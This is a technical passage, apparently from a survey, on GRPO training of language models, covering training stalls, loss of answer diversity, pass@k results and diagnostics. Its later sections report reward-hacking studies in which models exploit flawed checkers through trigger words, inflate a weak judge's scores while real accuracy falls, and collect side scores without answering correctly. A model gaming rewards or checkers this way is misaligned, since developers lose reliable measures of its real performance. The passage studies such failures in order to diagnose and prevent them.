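This doesn't show that group scaling usually causes a collapse. Wang's three baseline runs with the four-billion-parameter model used group scaling without the prediction bonus and finished with 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% success. They also had many all-fail groups early in training and the same penalty for invalid actions. A purely right-or-wrong reward is safer still, because it has no minor score for group scaling to enlarge.

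Group scaling may even help. *RAGEN-2* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant without this scaling, on four tasks. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, GRPO peaked at 70.9% success and Dr. GRPO at 23.2%. On the other three tasks, they were within one point of each other.

The FrozenLake result doesn't isolate the effect of group scaling. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, and its smaller advantages may have needed a higher learning rate. Wang's comparison without the bonus had the opposite result, with 57.9% success without group scaling and 42.9% with it, though each figure comes from one run. The penalty for invalid actions may have contributed to that gap, since group scaling also enlarges this penalty in groups where every attempt fails. The evidence gives a strong reason to avoid group scaling when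 a small, exploitable side score can dominate a group, but not when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

### Telling the failures apart

Reward variance alone can't distinguish a stall from a collapse, because it is low in both. *RAGEN-2* stops a run when the variance stays below a tenth of its early average for five steps. This is a useful alarm, but it doesn't identify the cause. The main difference is in the advantages of answers that are equally correct, so a developer should plot those along with the separate parts of the reward:

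| What to plot | Stall | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Groups tied on total reward | Many, often increasing | Possibly few, because a side score separates the answers |
| Advantages in groups tied on correctness | Close to zero | Full-sized, even if the side score has a tiny coefficient |
| Part of the gradient that comes from rewards | Shrinks | Stays large until the side score stops varying |
| Success at the task | Flat | Falls, sometimes after an early rise |
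| Side score | Little change | Rises towards its maximum |
| Behaviour | Little change | Becomes repetitive, sometimes with better formatting |

Plots for diagnosing a stall should include the tie rate (the Advantage Collapse Rate), split into all-right and all-wrong groups, and the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero. If every reward is zero, Verma recommends checking the reward variance within groups, the code that extracts the final answer, and the formatting reward. If some rewards are positive but success stays flat, Verma first asks whether the model can do the task at all.

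If success is already very low, a collapse may not show up as a drop. When Wang added the prediction bonus in HiddenRule-Gym, prediction accuracy reached 0.99 within about 20 steps, while success stayed near the level of random play. The success curve looked like a stall, and only the prediction accuracy showed what the model was learning. For tasks with probabilities, the plots should also include the Brier score or a comparison of forecasts with actual frequencies.

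Entropy falls both when a model collapses and when it becomes good at its task, so falling entropy alone is not enough to diagnose a collapse. Wang's rule gave a warning only when entropy had fallen, prediction accuracy was at least 0.95, and attempts lasted at least 95% of the permitted steps. It detected all three collapses in a separate set of runs, 13 to 73 steps in advance, and gave one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The thresholds suit this bonus, but the same approach could work with another side score and the repetitive behaviour it encourages.

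To confirm the cause, a developer can turn off the division by the group's standard deviation and change nothing else. A saved batch is enough for a first check. In a fully tied group, the advantages are zero with or without the division, so the change cannot fix a stall. In a group whose rewards differ only by a small bonus, the advantages shrink to about the size of the bonus. In Wang's all-fail groups, they dropped from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1.

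The developer can then resume training from a checkpoint saved before success began to fall, once with the division and once without it. If the side score keeps rising and success falls only in the run with the division, inflation caused the collapse. If both runs stay flat and most groups tie, training has stalled. Slower progress without the division is not evidence of either failure, because removing it also makes the useful updates smaller.

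If both runs collapse, the cause is outside the advantage calculation. Wang saw this kind of failure when training eight-billion-parameter models to predict observations through a separate loss term that bypassed that calculation. The success rate fell to zero in two of the three runs.

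## Effects on the variety of answers

GRPO often makes a model's answers more alike, even in runs that don't stall or collapse. A right-or-wrong verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the model gets no extra reward for keeping several methods of solving a problem. Training tends to favour the method the model already uses most.

### Why the commoner correct answer gains more

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the third is wrong, with probability 0.5. A softmax policy stores a number called a logit for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to e raised to that number. Each time an answer appears in a group, its advantage moves its logit. Common answers appear more often, so with a learning rate of 1 the average effect is

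change in logit = probability × advantage

The average reward here is 0.5. Without group scaling, each correct answer therefore has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one has −0.5:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rare, correct | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

Both correct answers become more likely, but the common one goes from 4 to 4.6 times as likely as the rare one. After five such updates, the common answer has a probability of 0.76, while the rare one has fallen to 0.095, below its starting point. Group scaling would double all three logit changes in the table, so it would speed up both learning and the loss of variety.

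The early narrowing would occur even if the rewards differed slightly. If the rare answer earned 1 and the common one 0.9, the rare answer's logit would rise by 0.054 and the common one's by 0.176, so the gap between them would still grow. The better answer would eventually catch up, because the common answer's advantage would disappear as the average reward approached 0.9. When the rewards are equal, nothing favours the rare answer at any stage. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the objective GRPO implicitly maximizes depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores as well as one that gives all the correct answers equally often.

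In a small simulation with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on the answer that was most likely at the start. When all three were equally likely at the start, chance differences in sampling determined which one it concentrated on.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different result with the replicator equation, a model of how types spread in a population. In their model, equally rewarded answers gain the same amount in logits, so the 4-to-1 ratio in the example would stay constant on average, and variety would shrink only through chance in sampling. A real language model doesn't match either calculation exactly, because it assigns logits to tokens rather than whole answers, and all its answers depend on the same weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which correct answers gain.

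### Rank bias in theorem proving

*Rewarding the Unlikely* looked for this effect by training DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in Lean, using GRPO on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, training clearly improved the success rate when the model was allowed 1 to 16 attempts at each. The gain shrank with more attempts, and at the largest numbers, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

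To find out why, the researchers took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the attempts at each by their probability under the original model. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs that started out more probable gained probability more often, and the rarest almost never did. The researchers call this pattern rank bias, and it also appeared in a toy task with 128 possible actions.

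Neglecting rare proofs matters most when a user can make many attempts at each theorem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a theorem in one attempt by a fifth. If the chance was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. If the chance was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

The paper attributes rank bias to the optimizer, since GRPO's objective doesn't itself favour common proofs. If each "answer" in the softmax argument stands for a family of similar proofs, as in Lochab and colleagues' analysis, rank bias may arise because a common family supplies more of the correct proofs in a group and their updates reinforce one another.

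The proposed remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays more for rare correct proofs:

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Rank runs from 1 for the most probable attempt to G for the least probable. In a group of eight with valid proofs at ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8, the least probable valid proof gets an advantage of +1.23 and the most probable gets +0.75, instead of +1 each.

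The training program skips groups that tied before this adjustment, so rarity alone never causes an update. A valid proof can still become less likely, contrary to the paper's claim that correctness still decides whether each attempt becomes more or less likely. If 31 of 32 proofs are valid, the most common one gets an advantage of about −0.55 because its reward is below the group's average. This may help explain why the number of different proofs fell early in training and later recovered when the experiments combined the bonus with two updates per batch.

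Taking more update steps on each batch also helped. Common proofs soon reach the clipping limit and stop contributing, so the later steps act mainly on rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each version solved in its 32 attempts during a single pass through the data:

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
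| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

In a separate run, the stronger KL penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought no substantial gain over the original model, so it wasn't responsible for most of the improvement. Each extra update also added about 70 seconds to a step that already took 190, and training became unstable at four updates per batch. The unlikeliness reward avoided the added time, but success at one or two attempts was slightly lower.

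Training a final model on about 11,000 theorems, with the unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch, raised pass@32 on the held-out theorems from 78.3% to 84.3% and pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of the same prover reached 84.8% and 87.5%, so the new model's advantage was small and appeared only at 128 attempts. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, pass@128 rose from 49.2% to 50.6%, just below the 51.2% of DeepSeek's version.

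### Narrowing without ties

Finely graded rewards don't prevent GRPO from narrowing the variety of answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on 10,000 chat prompts, using a learned reward model whose scores would rarely tie exactly. The average number of answers that differed in meaning fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers.

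One remedy, Darling, multiplies each answer's quality score by a diversity score, the share of the group's other answers that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier decides which answers mean the same. Answers of equal quality can therefore receive different rewards. If eight answers are all correct and seven use the same method, the eighth has a diversity score of 1 and the others have 1/7. If advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, the unusual answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.11. Ordinary GRPO would give all eight an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

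Darling also leaves out group scaling, and the researchers tested the two changes separately. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's:

| Version | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without group scaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Diversity reward with group scaling | 51.6% | 3.35 |
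| Diversity reward without group scaling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Leaving out group scaling by itself recovered only 0.2 of the 3.2 different answers that GRPO had lost. Inflation therefore explains little of the loss in this experiment, and exact ties probably explain none of it. Most of the loss seems to come from maximizing a reward that does not increase with variety.

Rewarding variety still helped on competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, where group scaling made little difference. Across four contests, a four-billion-parameter model trained with Darling averaged 26.9% on pass@1 and 61.0% on pass@128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. But the diversity score has to reflect meaning. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead, the model often switched languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, and pass@1 fell to 22.5%.

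Lochab and colleagues' remedy only redistributes the positive advantage among correct answers, keeping the total the same but giving more to answers that the model is less likely to generate. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points on three models. Pass@1 stayed about the same on two of them and fell by two points on the smallest.

### Implicit advantage symmetry

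*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety to the fact that GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group. In a softmax policy, this leaves the logit of every unsampled answer unchanged, even if the answer is correct. The probability of an unsampled correct answer can still fall, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The advantages sum to zero because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and this happens whether or not any answers tie.

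Yu and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying or dividing the positive advantages by ten while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems. Multiplying them made the model's output less varied and lowered pass@k (the rate of success within k attempts) at large k on two of three benchmarks. Dividing them gave higher pass@k than GRPO on all three, by a margin that grew with k.

Weakening the positive advantages encourages undirected exploration. When the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones, the logits of all unsampled answers rise, whether right or wrong, with larger increases for more likely answers. Yu and colleagues saw the model's output become steadily more random, and the number of questions it failed completely rose suddenly late in training.

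Their remedy, A-GRAE, therefore weakens the positive advantages mainly early in training. It multiplies them by the smaller of 1 and ω/α, where ω is the average reward in the batch and α is a setting no greater than 1. A second part shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones as ω rises. When each part was tested separately, the first mainly improved pass@k and the second mainly improved pass@1.

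On AMC23, a set of competition problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 40.6% to 60.2% but lowered pass@256 from 100% to 92.5%. A-GRAE reached 62.6% and 97.5%. On AIME 2025, a harder contest, A-GRAE raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 56.7%, only three more of the 30 problems. W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that also reduces the weight of correct answers, reached the same pass@256 on both, so A-GRAE's more elaborate schedule mainly improved pass@1.

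### The pass@k debate

Pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety. For a single prompt, it depends on the total probability of a correct answer, so a model that always gives the same correct solution has a perfect score. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured both by sampling 256 solutions to each of 200 problems per benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Pass@256 | Different first calculations | Different solution paths |
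|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 9.0 | 149 |
| GSM8K, after reinforcement learning | 97.5% | 2.2 | 22 |
| MATH-500, original Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 10.2 | 159 |
| MATH-500, after reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 3.3 | 25 |

The trained model used about one-sixth as many solution paths, but its pass@256 fell very little. A lower pass@k at large k means success has become very unlikely on some prompts, which can happen if the model converges on a method that doesn't work for them.

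Yue and colleagues made this comparison central to a debate in 2025. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026), they found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Problems that only the trained models solved made up at most 1% of two benchmarks. Many researchers concluded that this kind of training mostly concentrates a model's output on answers it could already give.

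Shan Yang's own comparison of 20 released models supports that conclusion. It divides each gain in pass@1 into the gains from finishing within the token limit, from being right more often, and from solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse case, where the original model solved a problem that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

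There is weaker evidence that training makes models worse at large k. Verma reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but on 30 problems that is a difference of one problem. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public models for a statistically reliable crossover, in which a gain at small k is followed by a loss at large k. Only one model met this test, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Token limits can also distort the comparison, because original models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. One model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens but a reliable one with 32,000.

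With the larger limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their original after about 10 to 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss within 128 attempts. In a controlled test on 3,000 other problems, Chen Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in four ways, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 and with a weak KL penalty. All four versions fell behind the original at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Using larger groups, which tie less often, did not prevent the loss.

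Other evidence suggests training can sometimes add abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, an unusually long training run. Its developers reported lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of prompts can extend what a model can solve, and that standard training can't do this because unsolved prompts give it nothing to learn from. Most released models therefore fit the view that training concentrates existing abilities, but these results don't show that every form of reinforcement learning has this limit. At very large k, a few successes may be lucky guesses.

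Accuracy can improve with less loss of variety than GRPO usually causes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 competition problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, while pass@256 stayed at about 61%. They then generated answers with the original model but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This hybrid reached 19.0% at pass@1 and 67.5% at pass@256. It also began its answers in 9.7 different ways per 16 attempts, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the original. Because the hybrid requires running both models at every token, Zhang and colleagues use it to study the gain from training, not as a practical method.

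Training directly for pass@k doesn't distinguish between tied correct answers either. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this training multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by k × (1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. For k = 8, that is 5.6 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.06 for one with a 50% success rate. This gives more weight to hard prompts but doesn't favor a rare correct answer over a common one.

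*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes most of the loss at large k to hard prompts that the original model solves only occasionally. Chen Yang found that training raised the success rate on most such prompts, often several-fold. But on 2% to 3% of the prompts that the original model had solved, the trained model's success rate fell to zero, usually because it kept repeating one wrong answer.

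Ties can't cause such a change directly, since a tied group produces no update from the reward, but they can prevent a correction. For a prompt that the model solves once in 128 attempts, 94% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. If updates from other prompts make one of those wrong answers more likely, the groups for this prompt will rarely contain the correct answer needed to make it less likely again.

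## Rewarding guesses, checker errors and side scores

A coarse reward can also teach a model to score well without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. A right-or-wrong verifier gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution, and it may accept some wrong answers. When answers tie on correctness, a side score such as length can determine the whole update. The problem can come from the reward, group scaling or both. A developer can test this by leaving out group scaling in one run and correcting the reward in another.

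### Lucky guesses

If one answer in a group of sixteen is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of sqrt(15), or 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. The model may have worked the answer out or picked it at random. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call the credit that goes to guessing the "spurious advantage". They split the model's success rate on a prompt into two parts:

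p = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

Here p_r is the chance that the model reaches the correct answer by reasoning, and p_g is its chance of being right otherwise. On a question with four options, p_g is about 1/4. If p_r is 0.1, the model succeeds 32.5% of the time, but reasoning accounts for only 31% of its successes.

An advantage of 3.87 is unusual on such questions. A model that only guessed among four options would get four answers in sixteen right on average, and each would have an advantage of 1.73. It would get exactly one right in only 5% of groups. A single lucky guess in a group is more common when there are more possible answers. With 21 equally likely options, it would occur in 37% of groups.

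Unlucky guesses get negative advantages, so training favours guessing on average only if guesses succeed more often than the model's other attempts. If guesses succeed 25% of the time and worked solutions 40%, the average advantage of a guess is negative, with or without group scaling. If worked solutions succeed only 15% of the time, the average advantage of a guess is positive. The fault then lies in the reward, because guesses earn more of it. Group scaling mainly adds noise, by making a lone success in a group of sixteen count 3.87 times as much as a success in a group where half the attempts succeed, compared with 1.9 times without scaling.

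Guessing can matter even in datasets without multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by the form of their answers and found that 56% had answers from a small set, such as whole numbers or simple fractions. That figure includes a borderline category, whole numbers from −100 to 100, which makes up 23% of the problems. A random guess among these numbers succeeds 1 time in 201, which meets the 0.5% threshold for a small set only after rounding. Without that category, the share is 33%.

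Most guesses on these problems would fail anyway. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so a model that picked one of the ten at random would be right about 2% of the time. The paper incorrectly gives this rate as 20.6%.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage. If n₊ answers in a group are correct and n₋ are incorrect, the advantages are:

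correct answer: +1

incorrect answer: −n₊/n₋

The advantages still sum to zero in a mixed group, but a lone correct answer no longer gets 3.87. However, the penalty for incorrect answers now depends more on the rest of the group. A lone incorrect answer among sixteen gets −15, compared with −3.87 in GRPO.

SignBalance also shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones. It multiplies the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect answers by n₊/G, the share of answers that are correct. In a group of sixteen, this multiplier is 0.06 with one correct answer and 0.94 with fifteen, while GRPO's is 0.24 in both cases. Any improvement could come from this shift rather than from an effect on guessing.

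Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of sixteen. The table compares SignBalance with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that trains only on mixed groups, among other changes:

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 | 56.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Minerva-Math | 6.3% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.1% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
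| MMLU-math | 52.9% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| SAT-Math | 65.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| AQuA | 29.5% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| AMC | 6.0% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Average | 34.2% | 36.3% | 36.6% |

SignBalance scored lower than GRPO on GSM8K and MATH-500, and no higher than DAPO on three of the four benchmarks with small answer sets (the last four in the table). Judging by the scores, SAT-Math had only 64 questions and AMC 83, so SignBalance led GRPO by four questions on each. Each run's scores also come from the checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks.

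With a three-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% on a different set of eight benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for GRPO and 42.6% for DAPO, though DAPO did better on MATH-500. A seven-billion-parameter search agent averaged 37.8% on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, the system its training was based on.

Gaps of one or two points between advantage formulas can easily be chance. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K scored 0.3 and 1.8 points higher in two runs with Dr. GRPO than with the standard formula. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by almost as much.

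The SignBalance experiments don't directly test the explanation about guessing either. The multiple-choice questions appeared only in the benchmarks, so the model was never rewarded for guessing the right letter. In the paper's two sample answers, the GRPO-trained model derives the right result and then picks the wrong letter, which is the opposite of a lucky guess.

A direct test would be to train a model on four-option multiple-choice questions and reward it only if it chose the right option under three different orderings. A random guesser would pass 1 time in 64 instead of 1 in 4. If guessing declined under this reward but persisted when the developer kept the original reward and removed only group scaling, the original reward was causing the guessing.

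### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. If every other answer in a group fails, a single false positive gets the largest possible advantage. Without the error, all the rewards in the group would have tied. Hard prompts are the most vulnerable to false positives. If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, about two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong.

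The harm depends mostly on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability f₊ and rejects correct ones at random with probability f₋. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that without group scaling, such errors multiply the average update by J. If both error rates are 10%, the average update is 80% as large and points in the same direction. The false positives add noise but don't consistently favour any wrong answer.

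Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with groups of sixteen, rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests that it passed. During training, they flipped test results from pass to fail and the reverse, or replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the real tests. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training without errors raised its best score to 0.900. The table shows how far below this the other runs peaked:

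| Source of errors | Error rate | Loss in best score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All results in a group flip together | 10% | 0.6 |
| All results in a group flip together | 20% | 0.4 |
| All results in a group flip together | 30% | 2.1 |
| All results in a group flip together | 40% | 8.3 |
| All results in a group flip together | 50% | 30.1 |
| One test's results flip for the whole group | 10% | 0.7 |
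| All of one answer's results flip together | 10% | 3.6 |
| Each result flips independently | 10% | 4.6 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | Varies | 2.9 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | Varies | 19.6 |

The reassuring title is based mainly on errors that affect a whole group at once, which are unusually harmless in GRPO. Flipping every result in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal size. If every answer in a group failed, flipping the results makes them all pass, so the group remains tied and no answer becomes a lone false positive.

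Errors in individual answers can create mixed rewards in a group whose answers should all get the same reward. If all sixteen programs fail every test and each has a 10% chance of having its results flipped, 81% of such groups end up with mixed rewards. Group scaling then turns these errors into full-strength updates. Without group scaling, all four kinds of flipping would have the same average effect at a given rate, so the larger losses probably come from noise, group scaling or both. Most of the runs with errors in individual answers used only one or two random seeds, so the exact losses are uncertain.

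The smaller judge caused a different problem, as its scores kept rising while the model's real score fell after an early peak. Plesner and colleagues say this is consistent with the model exploiting the judge but doesn't prove it.

In controlled experiments, models that exploited a flawed checker sometimes ended training with almost no correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was an opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised a flawed checker's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell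 from 30.5% to 2.2%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) investigated which false positives a model learns to exploit. A tiny model was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. Tripling the learning rate made the share rise by 60 percentage points.

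The difference arises because all the problems share the same weights. When the checker accepts a given wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others too, and when it rejects the answer, less likely. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with sampled GRPO, but their main experiments subtracted the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A model can therefore exploit a repeated error without group scaling, and the remedy is to fix the checker. The choice of which errors to fix also affects accuracy. Two corrections that removed equally many false positives led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

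Group scaling can still interfere with corrections to the rewards. Suppose a developer rechecks a random tenth of the answers and multiplies each correction by ten, so that the rewards are right on average. The centred rewards are also right on average, but each correction changes the standard deviation by which GRPO divides them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that group scaling defeats such corrections for this reason.

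A developer can locate the fault by rescoring a saved batch with a stricter checker and listing the wrong answers that the original accepted. If the same kinds of error recur across prompts, the reward needs fixing. If the errors are scattered, and leaving out group scaling improves accuracy on held-out problems, random errors inflated by the scaling are a more likely cause.

### Judges that change their scores

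A language model that grades answers from 1 to 10 may score the same answer differently from one time to the next. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter judge score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts sixteen times. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every scoring ranks the answers identically and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. The median W was 0.61. In extreme cases, the judge gave the same answer both a 2 and a 10.

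Average scores depended more on the prompt than on the answer, so many groups were probably close to a tie. If all eight answers in a group deserve an 8 and the judge mistakenly gives one a 7, that answer is penalized as much as if it had received a 2. The judge's error creates a false difference, which group scaling then enlarges.

Patel and colleagues propose treating each score as a series of pass-or-fail tests, one for each threshold k:

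A_i = the sum over k of w_k × (r_ik − mean_k) / std_k

Here r_ik is 1 if answer i scored at least k and 0 otherwise, and mean_k and std_k are the mean and standard deviation of r_ik over the group. The weight w_k is largest when about half of the answers score at least k, and it grows with k. The program then standardizes the results over the whole batch.

The method aims to stop one mistaken score from distorting the rest of the group, but much of this protection comes from the weights. Suppose a group's scores are 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and the 10 should have been a 6. In GRPO, the gap between the advantages of the 10 and a 6 is four times the gap between those of a 6 and a 5. Splitting the scores into thresholds without weights raises this ratio to 6, and adding the weights lowers it to 3.5. Each threshold still uses the group's own standard deviation, so a one-point error among tied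 answers is still inflated.

The better of the two weighting schemes raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.1%, and a four-billion-parameter model's from 44.2% to 44.9%. Another comparison suggests that noise reduction may not be the main reason for the improvement. It used MaxRL, a variant that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Taking the most common of 16 judge scores for each answer raised the AlpacaEval win rate only from 53.2% to 54.6%, while the threshold method reached 57.2% with one score per answer. Some of the threshold method's benefit may therefore come from its extra emphasis on high scores.

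A developer can check for this problem by scoring a saved batch several times and comparing the advantages computed from single scores with those computed from averages. If many advantages change sign, the judge is too unreliable. If the changes occur mostly in nearly tied groups, leaving out group scaling would reduce their effect. For learned reward models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

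### Length penalties

A side score is most harmful when answers in a group tie on the main score. With a three-valued logic verifier, credit for parsing alone can drive the update in groups without a true answer, and a small prediction bonus led the household-task agents to collapse. Length penalties can dominate the update in groups where every answer is correct.

*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes this problem for rewards that shrink slightly with each token. Suppose each token multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.9999. If seven correct answers have 1,000 tokens and an eighth has 1,100, their rewards are about 0.905 and 0.896. Group scaling then penalizes the eighth answer for its extra 100 tokens as heavily as if it had been wrong.

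Kassenaar and colleagues therefore left out the division. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning before it answered. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.6% to 78.2%, and its average answer shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. These results are for the complete method, which also limited the length of the two briefer modes and discouraged the model from always choosing the same mode. They added the term that encouraged variety after centring the rewards, so it still had an effect in tied groups and kept the size set by its coefficient.

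*APR* (2026), which penalizes redundant reasoning, avoids the problem in all-correct groups by training only on mixed ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) addresses all-wrong groups, where a length penalty makes shorter wrong answers more likely. Penalizing only correct answers leaves all-wrong groups tied, so the model learns nothing from them.

In mixed groups, a length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage even without group scaling. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three incorrect answers, in which a length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from +1 to −0.17, so training discourages it. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the advantage would be −0.055, which is still negative because the penalty lowers the answer's reward below the group's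 average.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) explains why length penalties applied only to correct answers reduce their credit more on hard prompts. Incorrect answers receive no penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. If two of eight answers are correct, subtracting the group's mean offsets only a quarter of the average correct answer's penalty, and even a correct answer of average length loses credit.

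Recomputing a saved batch's advantages without the division, as in the check for a collapse, shows whether the division has inflated a penalty. If a correct answer in a mixed group has a negative advantage both with and without the division, the penalty itself is too large.

### Gating side scores on correctness

Verma trained a four-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was the sum of five parts. The main part was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent also earned credit for using words from the retrieved passages (grounding) and lost credit for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

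The agent improved at first, answering 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right by step 500. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent another collapse.

Verma blames the sum itself, because the agent could collect the side scores without answering correctly. Changing their weights would only alter the most profitable way to do so. The solution was to multiply the side scores by a gate that depends on F1:

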